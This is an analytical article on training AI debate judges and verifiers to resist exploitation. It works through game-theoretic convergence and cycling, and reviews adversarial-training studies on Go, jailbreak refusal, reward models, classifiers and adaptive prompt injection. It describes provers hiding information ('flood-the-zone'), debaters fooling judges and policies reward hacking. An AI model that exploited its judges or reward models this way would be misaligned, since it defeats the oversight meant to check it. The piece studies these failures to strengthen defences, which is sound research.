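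When the prover and verifier commit at the same time, a perfect verifier is one possible equilibrium, but there can be others. If the verifier ignores every message, the prover has no reason to send useful ones, so the verifier has no reason to start reading them. Training could therefore converge to the kind of judge that Michael and colleagues feared, one that ignores the debate.

The prover can lower its loss by hiding information from the verifier. Suppose the right answer is "yes" for half of the problems, and the prover always argues for "yes". Its loss is −ln p, where p is the probability that the verifier assigns to "yes". If the prover's messages reveal nothing, the verifier always sets p to 0.5, and the loss is 0.69. If the messages are informative enough for the verifier to set p to 0.9 half the time and 0.1 the other half, the average loss rises to 1.20. Anil and colleagues call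 this strategy of hiding information "flood-the-zone", after the disinformation tactic.

This incentive depends on the logarithm. In Kenton and colleagues' debate training, the proposer's reward is the share of verdicts in its favour, which would average 0.5 in both cases. The incentive also requires a prover that anticipates how the verifier will adapt, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning only responds to the current judge. Flood-the-zone is therefore unlikely for a debate judge, at least in this pure form.

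Anil and colleagues also prove that training reaches the equilibrium in the toy task where the prover can send one of the symbols only when the bit is 1. If both players take gradient steps at the same time, and every permitted symbol starts with nonzero probability, the verifier learns to trust only that symbol. The proof of this result adds a term to the verifier's loss that keeps the verifier from becoming completely certain. If the prover leads, it learns to send only uninformative symbols. For games in which the verifier leads, they prove convergence only when training starts close enough to the equilibrium.

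### When the judge may make some mistakes

No language-model judge will be perfect, so a useful theorem has to allow for errors. Hammond and Adam-Day use a definition from the theory of interactive proofs. Let ε_c be the highest rate at which the verifier turns down the honest prover on any problem where the answer is "yes". Let ε_s be the highest rate at which any prover can get a "yes" on any problem where the answer is "no". The proof system is valid if

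$$\epsilon_c + \epsilon_s < 1$$

Error rates of 45% each would qualify, but the limits are still demanding because they apply to every problem and every prover. The developer could therefore run the exchange many times and take the majority verdict. With error rates of 45%, the majority of 1,000 independent runs would be right about 99.9% of the time. Repetition wouldn't help a judge that always falls for a certain trick, because its error rate on that trick is 100%.

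Hammond and Adam-Day argue that Anil and colleagues' match between equilibria and good verifiers no longer holds once errors are possible, because the verifier minimises its average loss. Suppose 99% of problems are of one kind and 1% are of another. One judge is always right on the common kind and always wrong on the rare kind, while another is right 95% of the time on both. The first is right more often overall, 99% against 95%, so it is the judge at equilibrium even though a prover can fool it on every rare problem.

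Hammond and Adam-Day restore the match by using the worst case instead of the average. If a valid proof system exists, a system is valid exactly when it is an approximate Stackelberg equilibrium of the new game, with the verifier leading. One way to train for the worst case is to add an adversary that picks the problems on which the verifier does worst. This would be a sensible addition to debate training, but the developer would need the correct answers to whatever problems the adversary picked. Hammond and Adam-Day didn't use such an adversary in their experiments.

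### A game with ten misleading cues

A small game shows when patching a judge ends. Suppose a proposer tries to get a wrong answer accepted by using one of N misleading cues, such as a fake citation or a claim that a colleague has checked the answer. The judge can resist k cues at a time, and it accepts the answer unless the proposer's cue is one of them.

If k = N and the developer retrains the judge on every attack collected so far, each repair adds one cue to those the judge resists, so it resists all N cues after at most N repairs.

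If the developer retrains only on the latest attack and the judge forgets earlier ones, the process can cycle forever. The proposer wins with one cue until the judge learns to resist it, then switches to a second. Once the judge learns to resist that one, the first works again. The judge has the capacity to resist every cue, but each round of training data contains only one. Including old attacks in each round would solve this problem.

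Replay can't help when the judge lacks the capacity to resist every cue. Suppose there are N = 10 cues, the judge can resist only k = 7 at once, and the developer always retrains on the seven most recent attacks. The proposer works through the first seven cues and moves on to the eighth. The judge can learn to resist the eighth only by losing its resistance to the first. The proposer then uses the ninth and tenth cues and returns to the first. Each new judge has three weaknesses, and a proposer that trains against it for long enough can win every time.

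The developer can limit the damage by saving the ten judges from one full cycle and picking one at random for each debate. Each of them resists seven neighbouring cues, so seven of the ten resist any given cue. Every cue now works 30% of the time, and the proposer gains nothing by switching. If the proposer also picks its cue at random, no judge can do better than resist it 70% of the time. The game is then at equilibrium, with an exploit rate of

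$$1 - \frac{k}{N} = 30\%$$

Lyu and colleagues' results suggest that a remaining exploit rate of 30% would lead to judge hacking mainly on hard problems, where the proposer's honest attempts win less than 30% of the time.

Taking the majority verdict of all ten saved judges would work even better here, because only three of them would accept any given cue. This amounts to building a larger judge that uses ten times the compute per verdict. It would also fail if the judges shared a weakness, as Zhou's panel of three models did.

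The number of cues is the least realistic part of the game. Ten cues can form 1,023 combinations, and more capable debaters may invent new cues. But a single repair may protect the judge against many similar tricks. We can't tell from the game which effect is larger.

### Why gradient training can spiral outward

Updates can also go in circles even when a robust judge exists. Let x be the judge's bias towards a confident tone, negative if the judge is biased against it. Let y be how confident the proposer sounds, negative if the tone is hesitant. Suppose the proposer's unfair advantage is xy. The judge adjusts x to reduce the advantage, and the proposer adjusts y to increase it. At the equilibrium, x and y are zero and tone makes no difference.

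If both take a gradient step of size η at the same time, the new values are

$$x' = x - \eta y, \qquad y' = y + \eta x$$

Squaring and adding them gives

$$x'^2 + y'^2 = (1 + \eta^2)(x^2 + y^2)$$

The right-hand side is always larger than x² + y², so every step moves the pair further from the equilibrium. If η is 0.1 and x and y both start at 1, the first step takes x to 0.9 and y to 1.1. The pair's distance from the equilibrium is about 1.6 times its starting value after 100 steps and about 145 times its starting value after 1,000.

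Meanwhile, the judge and proposer cycle about every 63 steps, and each swing is slightly wider than the last. When the judge favors a confident tone, the proposer becomes more confident. The judge then learns to penalize confidence, which makes the proposer hesitant, and the judge begins to favor confidence again.

Alternating updates stop the swings from growing. If the proposer responds to the judge's new value x′ instead of the old one, the quantity x² + y² − ηxy stays constant, so the pair keeps circling without drifting away. Anil and colleagues used alternating updates in their experiments.

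A penalty on large values can make the pair settle. If each step also shrinks x and y by 1%, the factor 1 + η² becomes 0.99² + 0.1² = 0.9901, and the pair spirals inward. Developers often penalise a model for drifting from its starting point, as Kirchner and colleagues did for their provers. This penalty has a similar damping effect, but can also hold the models slightly away from the true equilibrium.

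The outcome also depends on how far each side trains before the other updates. Suppose x and y must stay between −1 and 1, and the proposer finds its best response before each small step by the judge. If x starts at 1, the proposer chooses y = 1 and the judge lowers x to 0.9. After ten such steps, x reaches zero and then stays within one step of it. But if the judge also trains to its best response, it jumps from 1 to −1. The proposer then switches to a hesitant tone (y = −1), the judge jumps back to 1, and the cycle repeats forever. In this game, at least, the best approach is to train the proposer thoroughly and change the judge in small steps.

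Hammond and Adam-Day cite a more general result from Fiez and colleagues (2020). If the verifier learns much more slowly than the prover, training converges with high probability to the neighbourhood of an equilibrium led by the verifier. The result is only local. The full method also accounts for how each change to the verifier will alter the prover. This involves inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every weight in the prover, which is infeasible for a large language model.

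Language models have billions of weights and far more complicated losses than xy. The example proves that simultaneous training can fail to find a robust judge that exists, but we can't infer from it how often this happens in debate training.

### Averaging over old judges and attackers

Older methods from game theory deal with cycling by having each player respond to the opponent's whole history. In fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, each player chooses the best response to the average of everything the opponent has done so far. Julia Robinson proved the same year that these averages converge to an equilibrium whenever two players have finitely many options and one player's gain is the other's loss.

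A developer following this method would train each new judge on equal shares of the attacks from all previous attackers, and each new attacker against all previous judges. Kirchner and colleagues' replay scheme roughly does this for the judge, but their provers trained only against the latest verifier, so Robinson's theorem doesn't apply. Kim and Lee's scheme departs further from the method because it favours recent attacks, giving each round's attacks twice the share of the previous round's.

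Debate training also fails the condition that one player's gain is another's loss. The proposer's and critic's rewards add up to a constant, but the judge and the proposer both do well when the judge accepts a right answer. Lloyd Shapley showed in 1964 that fictitious play can cycle forever in games where the players' interests partly overlap. A developer could avoid this problem by training attackers solely to make the judge err, but would need questions with known answers to recognise and reward those errors.

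No-regret learning achieves something similar without requiring an exact best response in every round. A player's regret after T rounds is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single option in hindsight:

$$\text{Regret}_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(a_t) - \min_a \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(a)$$

Here a_t is the option chosen in round t, and ℓ_t(a) is the loss that option a would have caused in that round. One standard method gives every option a weight, chooses options at random in proportion to their weights, and lowers the weights of options that do badly. With n options and losses between 0 and 1, it keeps expected regret below √(T ln n / 2), whatever the opponent does. Regret per round therefore shrinks towards zero. Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire showed in the 1990s how such methods can solve games in which one side's gain is the other's loss.

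In the game with ten cues, the judge chooses seven cues to resist, which gives it 120 possible sets, and the proposer chooses one of the ten cues. After 1,000 rounds, regret per round is at most 0.049 for the judge and 0.034 for the proposer. The sum of these bounds, 0.083, limits how far the averages can be from the equilibrium. A new proposer could therefore fool the average judge in at most about 38% of debates, compared with 30% at equilibrium. After 10,000 rounds, the limit falls to about 33%.

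The "average judge" here means a random draw from all the judges saved during training. The theorems don't guarantee anything about the latest judge, or about a network made by averaging the saved judges' weights, so a developer who keeps only the final version loses the guarantee. In the cycle with ten cues and room for seven, the ten saved judges together were exactly at equilibrium, but a proposer could fool any one of them every time.

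### Building up a collection of strategies

Brendan McMahan, Geoffrey Gordon and Avrim Blum proposed a more efficient method, double oracle, in 2003. It starts with a few strategies for each player and calculates the equilibrium of this small game. It then searches all possible strategies for each player's best response to the opponent's equilibrium mix and adds any that improve on the current result. It repeats these steps until neither player can improve, at which point it has found an equilibrium of the full game.

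Suppose there are three cues, A, B and C, and a judge can resist two of them. The method might start with one judge, which resists A and B, and one cue, A.

| Round | Judges, by the cues they resist | Known cues | Exploit rate in the small game | Added next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AB | A | 0% | Cue C |
| 2 | AB | A, C | 100% | Judge BC |
| 3 | AB, BC | A, C | 50% | Judge AC |
| 4 | AB, BC, AC | A, C | 0% | Cue B |
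| 5 | AB, BC, AC | A, B, C | 33% | Nothing |

The method always finishes when there are finitely many strategies, because it never adds the same one twice. It is most useful when a few strategies are enough, but in this example it had to find every cue and every judge.

At round 4, the judge resists both known cues and the exploit rate is zero, but a proposer that used B would win every time. The method continues only because its search for a best response is perfect and finds B. Reinforcement learning isn't guaranteed to find B, and a developer whose attackers missed it would stop at round 4 and believe that the judge was robust.

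Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that there is no simple way to test a verifier against every sneaky prover in a family of models. Anil and colleagues recommend testing a verifier by freezing it and giving the prover far more resources than it had in training. Freezing the verifier prevents it from adapting to the prover's habits during the test. They add that there may still be hard-to-find false proofs that the verifier would accept.

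### How many mistakes before the judge is right?

Learning theory can sometimes limit the total number of mistakes a judge makes, even if an adversary chooses every debate. The simplest method is the halving algorithm. The developer starts with a list of candidate judges, one of which is always right, and gives the majority's verdict on each debate. After learning the correct verdict, the developer removes every candidate that got it wrong. When the majority is wrong, at least half of the candidates go. With |H| candidates, the number of mistakes is therefore at most

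$$\log_2 |H|$$

For a million candidates, this is 19.9, so the majority can make at most 19 mistakes. The adversary can decide when these happen but can't cause more, so in this setting updating ends in a robust judge.

The guarantee is much weaker for a language model. A model with 7 billion weights of 16 bits each has 2^(112 billion) possible settings, which gives a limit of 112 billion mistakes. With 256 debates per training step, the judge could be wrong in every debate for more than 400 million steps without exceeding that limit. Polling all the candidates would also be impossible. A real judge may learn much faster, because many settings behave alike and training doesn't try them at random, but this bound can't be used to work out how much faster.

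The method also depends on correct labels, because a single wrong one can remove the perfect judge from the list. If each of 19 labels has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the perfect judge has only a 38% chance of staying on the list.

A gentler method, which Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth called weighted majority, halves a candidate's weight after each error instead of removing the candidate. If the best of n candidates makes m errors, the weighted vote makes at most about 2.41 × (m + log₂ n) errors. Suppose the best of a million judges is wrong in 100 out of 10,000 debates. The weighted vote is then wrong in at most about 289 debates, or 2.9%. This method tolerates imperfect judges and some wrong labels, but the mistakes no longer end, because m keeps growing as long as an adversary can find errors in the best candidate.

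### The price of never accepting a wrong answer

*Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of analysis to a verifier that checks a chain of reasoning step by step and then learns where the first faulty step was. The reasoning can come in any order and can depend on the verifier's earlier verdicts. The results therefore also cover reasoning from a model that is learning to fool the verifier, provided that the labels are correct and one of the candidate verifiers is perfect.

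A verifier faces a steep trade-off between false accepts and false rejects. If it must never accept a faulty step, it has to reject any step that even one remaining candidate marks as faulty. Suppose exactly one of a million claims is false, and each candidate marks a different claim as the false one. The verifier might have to reject 999,999 true claims before it can identify the false one. If it is allowed one false accept, it can accept every claim until it accepts the false one, and that mistake shows which claim is false.

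Balcan and colleagues prove a general limit for verifiers with a fixed budget of false accepts. For a million candidates, it works out as follows:

| False accepts allowed | Most mistakes of both kinds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 |
| 1 | 1,413 |
| 2 | 181 |
| 3 | 70 |
| 18 or more | 19 |

False rejects often do little harm in their setting because the model writing the solution can try again, but in debate training each false reject rewards the critic for attacking a right answer. A developer who responds to a dangerous exploit by requiring that the judge never accept another wrong answer could therefore give the critic a very long run of undeserved wins.

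Results that assume a fixed source of examples are less relevant, since debaters change what they write. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025), which *Verify to Amplify* builds on, partly avoids this problem. It describes verifiers that reject all faulty reasoning on any problem they have learned to handle, including kinds of faulty reasoning that weren't in the training data. The guarantee doesn't extend to a new distribution of problems. That would matter less during debate training, when the developer controls the questions and the debaters change only their arguments, than after training, when users ask their own questions.

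Balcan and colleagues also compare two ways of collecting training data. A verifier can learn from exchanges shaped by its own verdicts, or only from exchanges between the generator (the model writing the reasoning) and an expert verifier. With the same number of examples, the second approach can produce many more false accepts. The increase can be proportional to the VC dimension of the set of candidate verifiers, which is the size of the largest collection of inputs that they can label in every possible way.

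In the example behind this result, the learned verifier wrongly rejects an early step, and the generator responds by taking a different path that contains a hidden error. The expert never rejects that early step, so the hidden error almost never appears in the expert's data. A debate judge trained only on debates in front of a better judge could have the same problem, because its own mistakes could lead the debaters to arguments that the better judge never saw.

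## What happened when attackers and defenders were trained against each other for many rounds?

In theory, repeated training could produce a robust judge or cycle endlessly, so experiments are needed to show which is more likely in practice. Hammond and Adam-Day updated a debate judge for eight rounds, but they tested it only with debaters that had trained alongside it. The more demanding experiments used defenders other than debate judges, including a Go program, a chatbot, reward models, and classifiers of images and text.

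The same defence can succeed by one measure and fail by another. One measure is whether the defender learns to beat the attackers it trained against. A much harder one is whether it also withstands new attackers. A third is whether new attackers that still win need more computing power to do so.

### Nine rounds of Go

KataGo is an open-source Go program that plays far better than any human. It searches ahead before each move, and the amount of search is counted in visits. About 64 visits are enough for superhuman play. Researchers had already trained an attacker that won 97% of its games against a 2022 version of KataGo at 4,096 visits, though the attacker loses to human amateurs. It wins by getting KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's stones and then capturing the ring, which a person would prevent by capturing the small group first.

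Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried to remove this weakness. They chose Go partly because robustness seemed easy to achieve there. KataGo is very strong, an attacker has few legal moves, and the rules settle who won. In each of nine rounds, they trained KataGo against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the attacker and the rest against itself, to preserve its ordinary strength.

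At 256 visits, KataGo soon won more than 95% of its games against each attacker it trained against. It also kept beating the attackers from earlier rounds, probably because its training data still included games against them. The attackers generally kept beating earlier versions of KataGo too. Both sides therefore kept improving rather than cycling through the same strategies, as they would have if each had lost the ability to beat its old opponents.

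No version of KataGo trained against the ninth and last attacker. This attacker won 59% of games against the final KataGo at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Training it took 26% as much compute as training the final KataGo, if KataGo's total includes its original training and the training of all the earlier attackers.

The team also trained two attackers against the final version without using the versions in between. One started from an early copy of the original attacker, from before it discovered the ring. With less than 5% of the defender's compute, it won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The other started from the finished original attacker and won 91% and 5% at the same visit counts. Both attackers were almost, but not fully, held out, because KataGo had trained against the original attacker in the first round.

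Deep search did not make the final KataGo safe. The ninth attacker still won often at 65,536 visits, even though it had trained against at most 512. The other two attackers may just have settled on weaker strategies. Their progress had stalled, but that is poor evidence that they had reached a limit, because the original attacker had also made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days (days of work for one graphics processor) before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search.

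A developer who stopped after round eight might also have wrongly concluded that no effective attacks were left to find. The fifth, sixth and eighth attackers did badly once KataGo used 16 visits or more, but the ninth, which trained for longer than most, beat every version of KataGo from every round. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the weaker attackers had got stuck refining the first partly successful approach they found.

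The defence also seems to have weakened ordinary play somewhat. With equal search, the undefended 2022 version won 66% of its games against the final one.

### Why the same weakness kept returning

All nine attackers won by capturing a ring. The ring's size and position varied between attackers, but the shape of the group inside it varied most. The second attacker built a very large inner group, those in rounds four to six built small ones, and the ninth settled on a small diamond. A person who can beat one of these attacks can almost certainly beat them all. KataGo apparently learned to handle particular rings but not the general rule for when a ring is in danger.

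This differs from Lyu and colleagues' masking runs, where a policy that lost one exploit switched to another kind. In Go, a slight variation on the old exploit still worked. KataGo had trained on many examples of that exploit, but the protection it gained was narrower than the kind hoped for in an earlier section, where retraining a judge on many examples of a trick would also protect it against similar tricks.

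Each attacker began as a copy of the last, which may partly explain why they kept forming rings. This can't be the full explanation, because the attacker that started without the ring strategy also learned it. KataGo's developer had suggested another cause, that the program's convolutional network may judge the safety of stones by a local rule that fails for large groups. The team tested this by training a new Go program that used a vision transformer instead. An attacker adapted to the new program still won 78% of games at 65,536 visits.

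Tseng and colleagues now suspect that self-play causes the weakness. A program that plays only itself faces an opponent with the same blind spots, so it may never see a ring of stones attacked properly. They did not test this, but the possibility is a concern for debate training, where the proposer and critic are often the same model.

KataGo's own history shows the same pattern outside the laboratory. From December 2022, its developer started a small share of the training games from positions that contained rings, and he added more positions as people reported new attacks. Researchers kept training new attackers against the latest version:

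| KataGo version | Win rate of an attacker trained against it, at 4,096 visits |
|---|---|
| June 2022, before the defence | 97% |
| May 2023 | 47% |
| December 2023 | 65% |
| May 2024 | 75% |

The attackers differed in their training, so the rise from 47% to 75% doesn't show that KataGo got worse. Comparing attackers against the last version is more informative. In February 2024, the developer added positions from two attackers that had beaten the December version to KataGo's training data. By May, one attacker's win rate had fallen from 65% to 3%. The other attacker, which used an unrelated trick of tempting KataGo to give away two stones, fell from 91% to zero at 512 visits. A developer who tested only with those two would have concluded that the problem was solved. But the attacker that won 75% needed only 293 more GPU-days of training, starting from a year-old attacker.

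### Can three rounds show convergence?

The chatbot experiment looks more encouraging. In *CHASE*, Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026) alternated between training a language model to refuse harmful requests and training an attacker to reword them. After each of three rounds, they tested the model with five published attack methods that were not used in its training. Scores run from 0, for a refusal or a useless answer, to 1, for a specific and convincing harmful answer.

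| | Mean score over the five attacks | Fall since the previous test |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.479 | |
| After round 1 | 0.272 | 0.207 |
| After round 2 | 0.162 | 0.110 |
| After round 3 | 0.115 | 0.047 |

The team takes the shrinking drops in the score as a sign that the game is converging, but a score that can't go below zero has to fall more slowly at some point, whether or not the game converges. If each drop continued to be 43% of the one before, as the last one was, the score would settle at about 0.08, but if each score continued to be 71% of the one before, as the last one also was, it would approach zero. Three rounds are too few to show which pattern will hold, and neither calculation allows for an attacker that finds something new in round four.

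Markasserithodi and colleagues tested the third-round model against five fixed attack methods, but did not train an attacker against it. Of the five, PAIR and TAP come closest to a trained attacker because they revise their requests in response to the model's answers. After round three, PAIR was still the most successful of the five, scoring 0.218 and 0.278 on the two sets of requests, while TAP scored 0.099 and 0.073.

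Against the attacker that trained alongside it, the model refused less often but gave away less in each answer. The share of the attacker's requests that got past a refusal rose from 51% to 62% to 76%, while the average score of the answers fell from 0.47 to 0.24 and then only slightly, to 0.22. That may be good enough for a chatbot, but a judge that can only accept or reject cannot make partial concessions, because any false accept earns the proposer the full reward.

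The team also trained the model on examples from PAIR alone. PAIR's score fell by 87% on one set of requests and 72% on the other, but the average over all five attacks fell by only 29%, compared with 43% after one round of the main method. Training on varied attacks evidently helps against unfamiliar ones. It also had a drawback, because the first-round model answered all 100 ordinary harmless requests in one test but only 44% of 250 harmless requests that were worded to look suspicious.

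Reward models are a closer match for a debate judge, because the policy that exploits them is trained only to earn reward. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of the process that many developers use to train chatbots from human preferences. In each round, the current policy wrote pairs of answers, and a much larger reward model, standing in for a human labeller, picked the better answer in each pair. The team retrained the smaller reward model on these choices, then trained the policy against it. The larger model also provided a "gold" score to compare with the score that the policy was maximising.

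In the first round, policies that had moved far from their starting point ended up with negative gold scores, although the reward model still scored them highly. In later rounds, the gold score stayed positive and the gap between the two scores narrowed. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a small gap remained after the fourth in every version of the method. In the most robust version, the policy restarted from the same point each round, so each reward model was tested against a newly trained policy that had not supplied any of its training data. This makes the result a fair test against new attackers, but only those similar to earlier ones.

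The levelling off may also depend on the length of training. In every round, the distribution of the reward model's scores first moved closer to that of the gold scores, then drifted away as the policy moved further from the examples the reward model had seen. A longer run might therefore widen a gap that looked nearly closed.

Results depended heavily on which labels were used to train the reward model and whether the policy was carried over between rounds. Pooling the labels from all rounds worked best, although it also gave the fourth reward model four times as much data as it would have had with only the latest labels. Carrying the same policy over from round to round worked worst. Once such a policy had learned to exploit the reward model, it did not recover even when the reward model improved, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. This is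 a reason to save earlier copies of the debaters in debate training and go back to them after an exploit has spread.

### A plateau that may not be one

In *The Adaptive Arms Race* (Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues, 2023), a study of image classifiers, the attacker's success went up and down before it levelled off. Attackers sent altered pictures to a classifier and saw only its answers. The defence watched for suspicious series of pictures and gave misleading answers to them. The researchers trained the attack and the defence in turn, and finally both together. The table shows how often two kinds of attack succeeded on small colour photographs.

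| Stage | First attack | Second attack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard attack, fixed defence | 0% | 7% |
| The attack learns | 93% | 85% |
| The defence learns against the standard attack | 0% | 0% |
| The attack learns again | 30% | 2% |
| The defence learns again | 0% | 0% |
| Both learn together, best result for the attack | 5% | 23% |
| Both learn together, best result for the defence | 0% | 1% |

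Whichever side learned last usually did well, as one would expect when the other side is not learning. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues conclude that success eventually plateaus at a level that depends on the pictures and the attack. They interpret this as an equilibrium, but the evidence is weak. The last two rows come from the same experiment with different settings, and their results for the second attack range from 1% to 23%. The attackers also received additional tools midway, so the stages are not repeats of the same contest. The paper also acknowledges that the usual guarantees of convergence do not apply when both sides learn at once.

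The researchers tested the defence that had been trained twice against a rival team's attack method. One version of the method never succeeded, and the other succeeded half the time. After the defence trained against the second version, that version's success rate fell to 5%. Even a real equilibrium between one attacker and one defender would therefore be little evidence of how the defender would do against a different attacker.

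### What it costs to attack

In the Go experiment, training a defender against an existing attack took much less compute than training the attacker. Over the nine rounds, the defenders took 282 GPU-days and the attackers 5,114, about 18 times as much. In round four, the defender needed 8 GPU-days and the attacker 1,195. The compute needed to train attackers limited the number of rounds, and Tseng and colleagues think a faster way to produce varied attacks might allow a full defence. Debate training has an advantage here because the developer trains the debaters anyway and collects their exploits as a by-product.

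Defenses can be useful if they make attacks take more training, even if some attack always exists. The Go results are mixed by this measure. The attacker that started without the ring strategy won 60% of games against the final KataGo at 256 visits after about 500 GPU-days of training, less than the original attacker had needed to exploit the undefended version. Nine rounds had not increased the training needed to beat KataGo at that level of search, though they had at higher levels. In Kirchner and colleagues' prover-verifier game, newly trained attackers also generally needed more steps against later verifiers.

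The research institute behind the Go study, FAR.AI, later measured this cost more systematically. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, trained language models as classifiers, for example to recognise spam, and then put them through rounds of adversarial training. They ran a new search for attacks against the defended models and recorded how much compute it needed to reach a given success rate. The relationship was roughly

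$$C_{\text{attack}} \propto (C_{\text{defence}})^{k}$$

where the two C's are the compute spent on each side. For every model size in the main comparison, k was below 1. If k were 0.5, for instance, a developer who spent four times as much on defence would only double the attacker's cost. An attacker whose budget grows as fast as the defender's would therefore succeed more and more often.

The balance shifted towards the defender as the models grew, and Howe and colleagues suggest that defence could eventually win if models are large enough. This is an extrapolation. Size alone didn't reliably help, since larger models without adversarial training were sometimes easier to fool than smaller ones. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), which also measures robustness by the attacker's compute, similarly finds that attacks on larger models take more compute, but that the models don't become more robust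 to the same degree.

The effort these attacks required doesn't translate directly to debate. The main attack on the classifiers had to search again for every text, but a proposer that learns a phrase the judge always believes can reuse it on every question.

The table brings the studies together.

| Study | Rounds | Did an attacker from outside the training face the final defender? | Main result |
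|---|---|---|---|
| Tseng and colleagues (Go) | 9 | Yes, two, besides the ninth attacker | Resisted past attackers and lost often to new ones |
| Markasserithodi and colleagues (chatbot) | 3 | Yes, five fixed methods, but no newly trained attacker | Unfamiliar attacks did much less harm |
| Wolf and colleagues (reward models) | 4 | Yes, a newly trained policy in the version with restarts | Less exploitation each round, but never none |
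| Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (images) | 2 to 3 | An outside attack faced an earlier defence | Success swung back and forth, then perhaps levelled off |
| Howe and colleagues (text classifiers) | Varied | A new search, mostly of a familiar kind | The attacker's cost rose more slowly than the defender's |

The two results that seem most hopeful, from the chatbot and the reward models, come from shorter contests with less determined attackers. They may still be right, but the Go study would also have looked better if it had ended at round eight.

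### How similar is a debate judge?

A debate judge is in a worse position than KataGo in several ways. Every game of Go ends with a winner under fixed rules, so each successful attack comes with a correct label. On the questions developers want to use debate for, a transcript in which the judge was fooled looks like any other. Debaters can write whatever they like, whereas a Go player has at most a few hundred moves to choose from each turn. KataGo was also much stronger than its attackers at ordinary Go, while a judge is often weaker than the debaters. A judge can reason for longer, much as KataGo can search for longer, but KataGo's search follows the exact rules of the game and a judge's reasoning has no comparable check.

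Like a judge, the chatbot reads persuasive text and has to avoid being misled by it. But the chatbot can simply refuse when in doubt, whereas a judge that rejects a correct answer rewards the critic.

Like a judge's scores, the scores from Wolf and colleagues' reward models train the policy. But the reward models scored one answer at a time, without an opponent's objections as input, and a labeller with perfect knowledge of the gold score corrected them every round. The models were also tiny, with 70 million parameters in the main reward model and 410 million in the policy, so improvement may fade at quite a different point for current models.

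The text classifiers most resemble a judge that only accepts or rejects. But in both classifier studies, the attacker altered an input without changing its correct label. A spam message with a few odd words added is still spam. In debate, the proposer writes a new solution each time, and someone has to work out whether it is right. The image study's defence, which looked at series of inputs instead of single ones, might carry over to debate. A developer could watch for a phrase that suddenly spreads through thousands of debates, even without knowing which answers are correct.

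None of these defenders has a critic. No one warns KataGo that its ring of stones is about to be captured, although any amateur could see it. In debate, a critic could give the judge such a warning even about an unfamiliar variant of an attack, which is the best reason to expect debate to do better than Go. But the critic has to notice what the judge misses, and a critic that has learned only by playing against a copy of itself may have the same gap in its experience that KataGo did.

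## What can a developer claim about a judge after the last update?

When the updates stop, the developer has to decide what to trust the judge with. The claim that the judge is robust could mean any of four things, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No known attack works | Tests on unseen examples of every attack collected so far | A new attack, or a variant of an old one |
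| No attacker within a stated budget succeeds | Several new attackers trained against the finished judge | A larger budget, or a luckier attacker |
| Exploits stayed rare throughout this run | Correct verdicts on a sample of debates from the whole run | Any other run |
| No attack exists | A proof that covers everything a debater could write | Nothing, if the proof's assumptions hold |

Testing can't establish that no attack on a language-model judge exists, because it covers only the attacks that someone tried. Nobody has a proof that none exists, either.

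Tests on known attacks are easy to run but can be badly misleading. The clearest evidence comes from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that defences that rarely failed against fixed attacks failed up to 50% of the time once the attacks adapted to them. Adaptive attacks can also change which defence looks better. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a new attacker against each defended model. On GPT-OSS-20B, the defence that did better on fixed tests let through 57.4% of the new attacks, while the other let through 37.0%. A developer who compares two versions of a judge by replaying old attacks could likewise pick the wrong one.

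A claim about attackers with a stated budget is stronger, but it means little without the details. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, recommends that reports of exploit rates state what counts as one case, the number of independent runs, the rule for identifying an exploit, and whether the behaviour persists once the loophole is closed. For a debate judge, the report should also give each attacker's compute, starting model and reward, since "our attackers failed" could otherwise refer to one small model trained for an hour.

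### Is it enough to survive one run?

One could argue that a judge used only for training needs to withstand only the debaters in that run, because its job is to supply a useful reward until training ends. Users interact with the proposer and never with the judge, and a blind spot that no debater finds has no effect on the proposer. On this view, delaying training until the judge can resist much stronger attackers would waste time and compute.

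Kenton and colleagues' experiments support this view. A lone proposer and a critic without a word limit both learned to fool the frozen judge, but the judge's verdicts stayed fairly stable in debates with a word-limited critic. A developer who required the judge to withstand every attacker of similar strength would have rejected it, even though it was good enough for the run with the word-limited critic.

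However, the developer can't know that exploits stayed rare until the run is over. Before training, they have to predict whether they will, and the best evidence would come from attackers trained under similar conditions. During the run, they can check only the debates for which they have reliable labels. On open research questions, they might detect no exploits because nobody recognised them.

Success in one training run is also weak evidence of success in the next. *SimHack* (2026), which tries to predict when reward hacking will begin, reports that the same starting policy can begin hacking at very different times if the developer changes the learning rate, the number of attempts or the order of the training material. A policy that hacks more often at the start can take longer before hacking dominates. This doesn't contradict Lyu and colleagues' forecasts, which worked within one fixed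 training recipe. A developer who reuses a judge with a different recipe should repeat the tests.

A longer run can go wrong even if the training recipe stays the same, because some exploits spread only after others have. A run without observed exploits is more reassuring if its debaters had stopped improving by the end, as Kenton and colleagues' apparently had, than if they were still learning new arguments.

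Stronger debaters are the most worrying case because they may write things that weaker ones never produce. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports that, in one environment, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model had a hack rate of 8%, while an 8-billion-parameter Llama model reached 48%. The models differ in more than size, but the paper also reports a size threshold below which hacking was rare. A judge that was robust to one generation of debaters therefore needs new tests before developers use it to train the next.

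Surviving one run is a sensible standard only for a judge that a developer uses once, on tasks with reliable labels, and checks throughout.

### What 3,000 clean trials show

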